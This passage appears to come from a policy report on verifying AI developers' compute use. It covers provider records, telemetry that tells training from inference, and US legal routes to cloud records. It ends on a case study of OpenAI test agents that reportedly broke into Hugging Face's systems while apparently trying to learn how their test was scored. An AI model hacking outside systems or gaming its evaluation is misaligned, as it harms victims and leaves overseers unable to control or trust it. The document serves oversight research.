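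*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of rules on AI computing into two tasks. One is to check that the declared uses are what the developer says they are. The other is to check that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. Providers' invoices help account for the known data centres, but they can't reveal one that nobody has told the auditor about.

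Even a small omission from the auditor's list of providers can matter a lot. Suppose that in the invented month the developer also rented 10,000 accelerators from a company not on the list. Those chips would be only 9% of its real fleet, but they would provide another 7.2 million accelerator-hours, as much as all the internal use it declared. The known providers' records would still match the developer's account perfectly.

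The developer's payments are probably the best place to look for a provider missing from the totals. A company that rents 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour pays $14.4 million a month, which has to appear somewhere in its accounts. The auditor can compare the computing costs in the audited accounts with the sum of the providers' invoices, then ask who received the difference. This check works less well when a developer pays with credits or shares, when its parent company supplies the machines, or when an affiliate signs the contract.

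Employees are another source of information. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A cluster of 10,000 chips needs engineers to run it, and an auditor could ask them which providers they use.

Providers could also compare their records, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share with each other, although US regulators have accepted similar exchanges about cybersecurity threats. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. For a known customer such as OpenAI, it would be simpler for each provider to send its totals to the same outside auditor.

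#### Can anyone detect a divided training run?

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that providers could together detect a training run that a developer divided among them to avoid reporting. Dividing the work does not reduce the total number of operations, and clusters training one model at the same time normally have to exchange large amounts of data.

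In their scheme, each provider flags a job as possible training if its total operations, its rate of operations or the speed of the connections between its machines exceeds a set limit. If the legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for a single job, so that the parts of a divided run are still flagged. The next step is to add up the operations of flagged jobs that belong to the same customer and could be parts of one run. If the sum exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined rate is high enough, someone inspects the customer more closely.

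The limit on the rate is meant to stop a developer from spreading the work over a longer time. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a model of 10²⁶ operations trained over three years, the limit would be roughly 3,100 H100s running continuously at 34% utilisation.

The argument depends on providers knowing who their customers are and reporting large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist wrote that such reporting was only partly in place and that the main obstacle was political. They also assumed that fewer than ten providers could host frontier training, few enough to keep the exchange of information manageable. They supported the scheme by reasoning through the possible cases and did not test it on real providers' data.

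Seferis and Fist say their method would also fail if separate clusters could train parts of a model almost independently, with little or no data passing between them. They thought existing experiments were too small to show whether this would work for frontier models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that recent advances could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware, so their method may not work for long.

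Another weakness, according to Rahman and Tajdari, is that each provider must be able to recognise training on its own machines. If a provider misses its part of the run, nobody can add that part to the total. Seferis and Fist had already argued that the classification need not be precise, because a provider can flag anything that might be training and accept some false alarms. That is reasonable for finding an unknown developer among thousands of ordinary customers, but less helpful with a company like OpenAI. At 34% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in a little over eight hours, so nearly everything such a company does at scale would be flagged.

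The method is even less suited to internal use, which is mostly inference. A developer can run copies of a finished model at several providers, and the copies don't need to communicate with each other. If ten thousand accelerators at one provider were running copies that wrote code for the developer's engineers, they would have no visible connection to the developer's machines elsewhere. The auditor would need a complete list of providers to include those accelerator hours in the total, and would still have to find out whom they served.

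## Telling training from inference by telemetry

The calculation for the invented month assumed that telemetry could separate training from inference perfectly. Three experiments published in 2026 suggest that it can do so almost perfectly for undisguised jobs on a few Nvidia chips. It is much less clear how well it would work in a real data centre, and none of the experiments tried to distinguish a developer's own inference from its customers'.

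### Why the two look different

In each training step, the model processes a batch of data (the forward pass), and the software works out how each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass) and then adjusts the parameters (the optimiser update). The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training on a given number of tokens therefore takes about three times as much energy as inference on them.

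A large training run spreads each batch over thousands of chips, which must combine their results before the next step. The chips compute together, then wait while they exchange updates, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which computing fills 55% to 80% of each step and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. On a big cluster, these swings can be very large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites jumps of tens of megawatts in the data centre's power use during the training of Meta's Llama 3.1.

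Inference has no common rhythm because requests arrive irregularly. Each request also starts with a computation-heavy "prefill" phase, in which the chip processes the whole prompt at once, followed by a "decode" phase, in which it generates the reply token by token and draws less power. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes chips that shift rapidly between prefill, decode and idleness. Separate copies of a model run independently, so their power peaks rarely coincide, and they exchange very little data.

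According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), an earlier study of cloud data centres found that inference left about 21% of power capacity spare, while training left only about 3% because the chips drew peak power at the same time.

Prefill is hard to distinguish from training because it keeps a chip's arithmetic units similarly busy. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of computation to memory traffic fell within the range for training. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the readings over time as well as their levels.

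### Three experiments

The idea of recognising jobs from measurements predates these experiments. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 challenge based on data from MIT's Supercloud as evidence that software could already identify AI jobs when nobody was trying to hide them.

In June 2026 they published a much broader test, using the nine built-in readings that Nvidia chips can report once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, with at most eight chips working together. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They split the readings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each window, and fitted a random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

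The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs not used to fit it. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. These figures include 421 training runs that Rahman and Tajdari had disguised. The classifier made no mistakes on new, undisguised jobs when it had been fitted to examples from all nine chip models. Classifiers fitted to a single consumer chip did far worse, often labelling fewer than half of the cases correctly on data-centre chips.

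In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reported measurements of current taken from outside the chip, so that a customer who controlled the software could not forge them. A probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 took 10 million samples a second. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 1,610 five-second traces, 930 of them undisguised. On the undisguised traces, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with about 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. The best clue was the optimiser update, which spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so the chip briefly draws less current.

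Their "inference", however, was only prefill. The chip never generated a reply, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about a chatbot, which has to do both prefill and generation.

In October, Kimpson and colleagues tested detection at the building's power meter instead of the chip, but only in simulation. Their method tracks the once-a-second rhythm of training as it speeds up or slows down. They set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. The method then detected every run when the rhythm was fairly steady and 96% of runs when it varied the most. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

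Deliberate disguise lowered detection in all three experiments, in the hardest cases to below half.

### What an alarm is worth

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose a developer declares 10,000 jobs as inference, and 1% of them (100 jobs) are really training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag 99 of those 100 jobs. It would also flag 3.06% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 303 jobs. Only 99 of the 402 alarms, about a quarter, would be correct. In general:

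share of alarms that are correct = recall × p ÷ (recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of declared inference that is really training. The answer depends heavily on p, which the auditor doesn't know:

| Declared inference that is really training | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 97% |

More than half of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment were training, so about 97% of their alarms were correct. An auditor monitoring an honest developer's inference cluster would find a much lower share correct, because few if any of the runs there would be training.

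An alarm is still useful evidence. Its likelihood ratio is about 32 (98.9 ÷ 3.06), which raises the odds that a job is training from 1:99 to roughly 1:3. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring, since only about one of the 9,598 unflagged jobs would be training if nobody disguised their training jobs.

This calculation treats each job as a single decision, but the published rates are for 30-second windows. A chip that did nothing but inference for a day would produce 2,880 such windows and, at 3.06%, about 88 false alarms. An auditor should therefore ignore isolated alarms and look for ones that last for hours across many chips. This would remove nearly all the errors if they were random, but they probably aren't, because a type of inference that resembles training will resemble it all day.

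Kimpson and colleagues combined a day of five-minute windows into one decision. They got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days on which the main workload was inference. At that rate, and with a recall of 98.9%, about 87% of alarms would be correct in the 1% case. But their simulated inference had no regular rhythm, and they warn that real inference sometimes does, for example when a company runs a large batch of evaluations or uses a group of servers only for prefill.

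Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The auditor could first have the provider preserve the raw readings and count the chips involved. A few chips could not have trained a frontier model, so an alarm involving only a few may need no further work. If many were involved, the auditor could check whether the network counters also show the heavy, regular exchange of data that training needs, then ask the developer for the job's log. If doubt remained, the developer could rerun the declared job on the same machines while the provider recorded it. A trace that matched the original would suggest a false alarm.

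Scher and Thiergart suggest making such recordings in advance. An inspector would watch the developer run its usual permitted jobs, record what they look like, and later investigate anything that looks different. Kimpson tested a version of this on one H200 with a very small model. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate during real work is still uncertain.

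Such a detector can only show that a job differs from the recordings, which can happen for reasons other than training. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the detector flagged all prefill. A developer that serves dozens of models would need a very large set of recordings. The auditor would have to witness the recording, because a faulty set can make the detector miss training without any sign of a problem.

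### From the laboratory to a provider

Kimpson also showed that a classifier can transfer poorly. Kimpson tested both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip, made with a different sampling rate and a much smaller AI model. One version labelled all the prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed one of the disguised training runs, and an auditor could not have known beforehand which version to trust.

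This matters because real inference may consist largely of prefill. *AGFT* (2025), a study of saving power during inference, reports that 91.6% of the requests in a 2024 sample from Microsoft Azure were "context-heavy", with long prompts relative to the replies. The sample is two years old, but the proportion may well have stayed high because coding agents read many files before changing a few lines. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a system that serves many users at once, so nobody knows how their 3.06% would change on such traffic.

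Chip type is an even bigger gap for Anthropic, which relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. The two hardware experiments used only Nvidia chips. Amazon and Google could probably build classifiers for their own chips, since they have plenty of training and inference workloads to learn from, but an auditor could not assume that the published 98.2% figure would hold for those chips.

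Jobs are also hard to tell apart on shared clusters. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, could not assign network traffic to individual jobs because the switches counted all the jobs' traffic together. Its readings also came only once a minute, which smoothed out the short bursts of traffic within each training step. Power meters also measure the jobs' combined use. Kimpson and colleagues' method would detect the rhythm of any sizeable training job, including one the developer was allowed to run, such as the smaller-scale research during Anthropic's delay.

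The rhythm may also be absent for innocent reasons. Large power swings cause problems for electricity grids, and *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) cites industry work on reducing them. If a data centre smooths its power draw to help the grid, the training rhythm could be undetectable at the building's edge, and the provider would need readings from closer to the chips.

Some of these difficulties shrink when a developer rents a whole cluster, as the largest developers do. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips, and they expect larger runs to stay distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. A secret pretraining run on tens of thousands of chips for several weeks is therefore probably the easiest kind to detect by telemetry, although nobody has published a test close to that size.

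### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines generating attempts, which is inference, with training on them. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes three ways to arrange this. Generation and training can take turns on the same chips, take turns on separate groups of chips, or run at the same time on separate groups. With separate groups, one would look to a provider like training and the other like serving requests.

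Generation often takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *RollPacker* (2025) found that generation took about 70% of each step and training took 21% to 23%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) measured 49% for generation on ordinary requests and 58% when the model reasoned at length. In a small test on four GPUs, *Singularity-Bench* (2026) found that pretraining kept them steadily busy, while reinforcement learning used them in short, frequent bursts.

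None of the three experiments lists reinforcement learning among its types of training. Even a perfect classifier would label part of such a run as training and part as inference, which could badly distort the accounts. Suppose that a third of the 36 million training hours in the invented month went to reinforcement learning, and that the chips spent 70% of that time generating. The classifier would count 8.4 million of the developer's training hours as inference, more than the 7.2 million it declared as internal use. The auditor and the developer would have to agree beforehand which category these hours belong to.

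Network traffic might identify some reinforcement-learning runs. Sharma and colleagues explain that after each update, the software sends the new parameters to the chips that generate the attempts. A group of chips that receives new parameters every few minutes is probably part of such a run, since a developer would have little reason to change a customer product so often. This reasoning is based on how the software works, and the three experiments did not test it.

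### Whose inference is it?

None of these classifiers separates a developer's internal inference from inference for its customers. Rahman and Tajdari's sorts workloads into training, inference and other. The chip does the same calculations whoever sent the prompt, so better sensors or more examples would not solve the problem.

The amount of compute involved can be large. The developers of Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours generating and filtering training data, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). All of that work went into developing the models, but a classifier would probably have labeled most of it as inference, just as it would a chatbot's replies.

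Measuring the data that leaves the cluster and the daily pattern of demand might also narrow the range. The uses suggested below are untested inferences.

#### Traffic leaving the cluster

Serving customers should send data out of the building, because customers have to receive their replies, while model-generated training data can stay inside. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that when a service streams its reply one token at a time, the packaging adds about 200 bytes to each token. The 57.6 trillion tokens that customers received in the invented month would then need about 11.5 petabytes of outgoing traffic, or 4.4 gigabytes a second on average. Providers commonly bill for outgoing data, so an auditor could compare this estimate with the billed traffic.

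However, only a very large shortfall would contradict the developer. If it sent each reply in one piece instead of streaming it, the text would take roughly four bytes per token, about a fiftieth as much traffic. High traffic would not prove that the work was for customers either, because employees also receive their replies outside the data centre. The outgoing traffic is normally encrypted, and if customers' requests pass through the developer's own servers first, the provider may see the same destination for customers' and employees' replies.

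Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would record a hash, or digital fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind a random sample of hashes. An auditor who checked 3,200 of them would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that had misreported one record in a thousand. If the records included the account that sent each request, the auditor could also estimate how much of the traffic was for customers. The device is still a design, and it would not record work that stayed inside the data centre.

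#### Daily patterns

People use chatbots more at some hours than at others. *SageServe* (2025) describes a daily cycle in requests from users who expect an answer within a minute, and *DualScale* (2026) finds daily cycles in a week of Azure's inference traffic, along with sharp swings from one second to the next. Automated research can run all night, so a cluster whose load barely changes between day and night might be doing a lot of internal work.

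An auditor could try to estimate how much of a developer's inference load comes from internal use. Suppose a cloud company also sells the developer's model, and demand from its customers falls by 60% at night, while the load on the developer's own inference cluster falls by only 30%. If the developer's customers keep the same hours as the cloud company's and internal use is constant, customers account for half of the cluster's daytime load (0.3 ÷ 0.6) and internal use for the other half.

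Both assumptions are doubtful. Customers also send work that can wait. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) describes batches of thousands to millions of requests arriving at once. A developer could process these overnight, which would make internal use look larger than it was. Engineers who use the model mainly during office hours would make internal use look smaller. A developer with customers around the world might have little daily cycle to measure.

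## Obtaining the records through US legal process

Every method so far requires the auditor to have the provider's records already. A provider has little reason to volunteer them, since it promises its customers confidentiality and may own part of the developer that the records would embarrass. Under US law, a provider can be forced to hand records over, but only at the demand of a litigant or a government official, so a researcher who merely doubts a developer's figures cannot compel disclosure. Oddly, a private company suing a developer can get the provider's most useful records more easily than a consumer-protection agency investigating that developer can.

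### Who can demand records

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | Does the developer find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil subpoena (Rule 45) | Lawyers for either side in a federal lawsuit | The records are relevant and the request is proportionate to the case | Yes, beforehand, if it is a party to the lawsuit |
| FTC civil investigative demand | The FTC, when it investigates a possible violation | The inquiry is within its authority and the records are reasonably relevant | Only if the provider or the FTC chooses to tell it |
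| FTC section 6(b) order | The FTC, including for general studies | Much the same, with no suspicion needed | Only if the provider or the FTC chooses to tell it |
| State attorney-general subpoena | The attorney general, usually under a consumer-protection law | Much the same, with variations between states | Usually only if the provider or the state chooses to tell it |
| Grand-jury subpoena | Prosecutors | Very little, unless the records could not possibly be relevant | The provider may tell it, unless a court forbids that |
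| Court order under the Stored Communications Act | Criminal investigators | Specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation | The provider may tell it, unless a court forbids that |
| Search warrant | Criminal investigators | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | The provider may tell it, unless a court forbids that |

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a lawyer in a lawsuit demand documents from a company outside the case, such as a cloud provider, without asking a judge first. The lawyer must send the other side a copy of the subpoena before serving it, so a developer that is being sued can ask the judge to protect its secrets. The provider has up to 14 days to object in writing. If it objects, the lawyer must persuade a judge to order compliance. The judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that puts an undue burden on the provider.

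Once Anthropic or OpenAI has listed its shares, investors who sue over a misleading statement about computing could demand the cloud provider's records. But the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 normally blocks such demands until a judge refuses to dismiss the case, which can take a year or more. Many of the detailed logs would have expired by then, unless the judge allowed an early demand to preserve them.

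The FTC can act before anyone sues. Its civil investigative demands work like subpoenas and can also require written answers or testimony. It can send them to any company that may hold relevant evidence, even one it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing. A company that objects has at most 20 days to petition the FTC itself, and if it still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts usually agree, because under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) it is enough that the agency has authority for the inquiry, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant.

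The FTC could in principle get complete records through Section 6(b) orders, which it used for its study of AI partnerships, by asking every large provider how many accelerator-hours it supplied to each frontier developer in a quarter. However, the Stored Communications Act probably prevents providers from answering without the developer's consent. A smaller obstacle is that putting the same questions to ten or more companies requires approval from the White House budget office. The FTC therefore often limits such studies to nine companies, which would be enough to cover the main suppliers of OpenAI or Anthropic.

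State attorneys general have similar powers. The Alabama Attorney General's (2026) subpoena to OpenAI cites section 8-19-9 of the state's code, part of its consumer-protection law. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" to include parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates. Renting machines to OpenAI would not by itself make a provider an affiliate, so the state would need to send the provider a separate subpoena. If a company refuses to comply, the attorney general normally has to ask a state court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can argue that the subpoena is too broad or that the state lacks jurisdiction.

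A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide in secret whether to charge someone with a serious crime. Prosecutors issue subpoenas in its name. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a judge rejects a relevance objection to a subpoena unless there is "no reasonable possibility" that the records would help the investigation. Secrecy rules generally prevent prosecutors from publishing what they receive or passing it to civil regulators. Prosecutors could therefore compare every provider's records with a developer's own account of its compute use without outsiders learning the result.

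### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what cloud companies may disclose about their customers, even in response to an otherwise valid demand. It covers companies that carry people's messages and those that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave sell processing to a wide range of customers, so the Act almost certainly covers them.

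SpaceX is a harder case because it leased two whole facilities to Anthropic under a negotiated contract. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company did not serve "the public" by letting its hired consultants use its email system. A court might or might not extend that reasoning to a data centre with very few tenants.

The Act does not protect the records of a landlord, an electricity company or a chip maker, because they offer no computing service. The FTC could therefore more easily demand the power readings for a building Anthropic leases than Amazon's list of Anthropic's machines.

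#### Contents and other records

The Act's strictest rules apply to the contents of communications, which include any information about their substance or meaning. Prompts and training data that a developer stores on rented machines would probably count as contents. Invoices, machine assignments and chip readings are non-content records, which describe a customer's use of a service rather than the data it stores or processes there. A label such as "team: evals" is borderline because the customer wrote it.

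Sections 2702 and 2703 of the Act allow a provider to give non-content records to anyone outside government. The provider can give them to a government body only if that body has the right legal process, the customer has consented, or an exception such as an emergency applies. A company suing OpenAI could therefore use an ordinary civil subpoena to get Microsoft's list of the machines it assigned to OpenAI.

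With a subpoena, a government body can get only basic subscriber data: the customer's name and address, account numbers and network addresses, length and types of service, session times and durations, and means of payment. For any other non-content record, the government needs the customer's consent, a warrant or a court order under section 2703(d). A judge can issue that order only if the government presents specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are "relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation".

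Section 2703(d) orders and criminal warrants require a criminal investigation, so most of the officials now investigating AI developers cannot get them. The FTC and the state attorneys general are mainly using civil consumer-protection laws.

Suing the developer may not help a government agency get the cloud provider's records. In *FTC v. Netscape* (2000), a federal court in California refused to let the FTC use a civil subpoena to get even basic subscriber data during a lawsuit. The Stored Communications Act allows administrative, grand-jury and trial subpoenas, and the court held that a subpoena for gathering evidence before trial was none of these.

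The Act's ban on disclosing contents has no exception for private civil subpoenas, so private litigants have to get contents from the developer. Its text still allows the government to subpoena some stored contents with notice to the customer. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers now generally insist on one for any content.

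#### An invoice, a machine log and a prompt

| Record held by the provider | Private litigant | FTC or attorney general in a civil case | Criminal investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Civil subpoena | Agency subpoena for the basic items; probably the developer's consent for the rest | Grand-jury subpoena for the basic items; court order for the rest |
| Machine-assignment log | Civil subpoena | The developer's consent | Court order or warrant |
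| Stored prompt | The developer's consent | The developer's consent, in practice | Warrant |

An invoice contains both kinds of non-content record. The account holder, the type of machine and the bank account are basic subscriber data. The 192 machine-hours in the earlier example might not qualify, because a court would have to treat them as the "duration" of a session. A cautious provider might therefore black out the quantities, which an auditor needs most.

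A machine-assignment log goes beyond basic data because it lists each machine, its location and the dates. An agency could argue that some of those dates are session times, but it would probably not get the whole log with that argument.

The legal treatment of a stored prompt depends on who wrote it. If an OpenAI engineer wrote it and OpenAI stored it on Azure, OpenAI is Microsoft's customer and can consent to its release. If a ChatGPT user wrote it, that user also has privacy interests, and OpenAI may itself count as a provider under the Act. In both cases the prompt must still exist, and Abdalla (2026) reports in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that what governments can obtain from AI companies depends on whether the companies keep the data and can link it to a particular user.

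The Act restricts the provider but not the customer, so an investigator can also demand the developer's own copies of its invoices and logs, though these lack the advantage of an independent record. Once there is a lawsuit, a better approach is to have the judge order the developer to consent to the provider's disclosure. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal judge ruled that Detroit had to consent to the release of city employees' text messages by its former provider. If a court ordered OpenAI to consent in the same way, Microsoft could send the records straight to the investigators, and OpenAI could not edit them first.

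#### Preserving records

Under section 2703(f), any government body can require a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. The provider does not have to record anything new. The request needs neither a judge's approval nor supporting evidence. The FTC could use this power in a civil case even though it could not yet obtain most of the records.

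Private litigants have no equivalent. They can ask a provider in writing to keep records, but a company outside the lawsuit usually has no duty to do so before it receives a subpoena.

### Whether the Constitution protects records of computing

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so the police normally need a warrant to get a record in which someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Two Supreme Court decisions support different conclusions about whether they need one for cloud records.

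In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents used subpoenas to get a suspected whiskey bootlegger's records from two banks. The Court held that he had no protected interest in the records, because they were the banks' own business records and he had chosen to share the information with the banks. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied similar reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials.

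In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had used a section 2703(d) order to get 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company. The Court held 5–4 that they needed a warrant because phones create these records automatically, people can hardly live without a phone, and the records reveal a great deal about a person's life. The Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

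Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, applies these cases to cloud providers and concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect records of compute purchased, usage logs or details of which resources the provider assigned, because providers use them for routine business. Lu thinks encrypted data probably is protected, because the customer has deliberately kept it from the provider.

The government has a strong argument for treating these records like the bank records in *Miller*. Amazon counts the hours used on its own machines to bill for them, and Anthropic knows this. Anthropic is also a company, and the Court said in *Morton Salt* that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. A cluster's schedule does not reveal anyone's family, religion or health.

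A developer would have a better argument about telemetry. The phone records in *Carpenter* averaged about 100 location points a day, whereas an Nvidia chip that reports nine measurements every second produces 777,600 readings a day. The chip produces these readings automatically, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could realistically train a frontier model without renting machines. Analysts can also infer from the readings what a tenant is doing on the machine.

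Two further cases help the developer. Lu discusses *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Court held that using a thermal camera to measure the heat coming from a house was a search. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city searched people's homes when it collected their electricity readings every 15 minutes, although it found the search reasonable. Both decisions concerned homes, which get the strongest protection, so they give weaker support to a company with a rented data centre.

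The government would very probably win a dispute over an invoice or a machine-assignment log. It also has the stronger argument over telemetry, but a prosecutor who wanted months of second-by-second readings would be wise to get a warrant, because a court that rejected that argument could exclude the evidence.

Scholars disagree even about encrypted contents. According to Lu, Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create an expectation of privacy, because it is like translating a text into another language. Other scholars reply that encryption is more like a lock, because nobody can guess a good key the way they could learn a language. Courts are also divided over whether customers give up their rights by accepting a provider's terms of service. *Warshak* held that customers could still reasonably expect privacy from the government even though their provider had a right to look at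 their email.

Asking a provider to do something new is riskier than asking for records it already has. Lu explains that the Fourth Amendment does not normally apply to a private company's searches, but it does if the company is acting as the government's agent. In 2020, in a different case also called *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files for images of child abuse, because no law required the scanning. If the government ordered Microsoft to inspect OpenAI's training data, Microsoft would look much more like a government agent.

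Lu also sees a free-speech problem with some demands. Courts usually let the government require companies to report plain commercial facts, such as how much compute a training run used and when. They might be stricter if a provider had to judge whether a customer's model could serve a malicious purpose. This is another reason to ask providers only for measurements and have someone else assess the models.

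### Trade secrets and use in court

Developers will almost certainly call their computing records trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from the size of OpenAI's clusters, the prices it pays and the dates of its training runs. But American courts recognise no absolute right to withhold trade secrets. Under Rule 45, a judge can order a provider to produce them if the requester shows a substantial need that it cannot otherwise meet without undue hardship, and ensures that the provider is reasonably compensated.

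The judge can also limit who sees the records. In lawsuits between competitors, often only the outside lawyers and experts may read the most sensitive documents. The FTC may not publish trade secrets it obtains, and records it collects through compulsory process are exempt from public-records requests. These protections make judges more willing to order disclosure, but because of them the public might learn that a developer had misstated its compute use without learning by how much.

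Once a party has the records, it must get them admitted as evidence. Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for records that a company made at about the time of the event, as a regular practice and in the course of its normal business. The other side can still keep a record out by showing that its source or the method used to make it was untrustworthy.

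Under Rule 902(11), a provider's records manager can confirm these points in a signed certificate instead of testifying in court. The party using the records must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge them. An invoice or a provisioning record should qualify easily.

Many courts do not treat telemetry as hearsay, because no person makes a statement when a chip records its power draw. The party using the data still has to show that the system produces accurate results, and can do so with a certificate under Rule 902(13). A large cluster produces far too many readings to present in court, but Rule 1006 allows a summary, as long as the other side can examine the original data.

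A report that a provider writes for an investigation does not get the same treatment. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement after an accident as a business record, because the railway's business was running trains, not preparing for lawsuits. If Amazon compiled a report for prosecutors concluding that a month of traffic "looked like" training, an expert would probably have to defend that conclusion in court. Federal judges may consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, so the classifiers' false alarms would matter.

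### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several authorities soon began investigating. The incident is a useful test case because it involved OpenAI's internal use of its agents, not use by its customers.

#### Whose records the investigators asked for

In August, the evaluation group METR reported from its investigation that about 700 agents had taken part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. METR could hardly have judged the agents' motives without OpenAI's logs of their reasoning, which a cloud provider does not normally have.

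According to Forkast, a group of Republican attorneys general led by Iowa's also demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence and warned of court sanctions if it did not. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to the company on 24 August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena defines OpenAI broadly enough to include its non-profit foundation and board members, and that the state wants the names of staff who raised safety concerns.

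California opened a formal investigation in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had by then produced public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

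The complaint also cites OpenAI's statement to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. A spokesman said that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the attorney general (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

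The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC also planned to question executives and to send demands to "third-party AI organisations" later. These could include cloud providers, but Stanciuc does not name any.

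None of the announced demands went to a cloud provider. A provider may have received an undisclosed request, since the FTC can send demands without announcing them and a grand jury works in secret. On the public evidence, though, the investigators relied on OpenAI for nearly all their information about what happened inside its systems.

The main independent records came from the victim, Hugging Face, which had logs of what happened on its own servers. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. Most questions about internal use don't involve a victim who has logs. If the agents had spent those days speeding up OpenAI's research against the company's own rules, only the cloud providers would have had outside records.

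#### What a provider could have added

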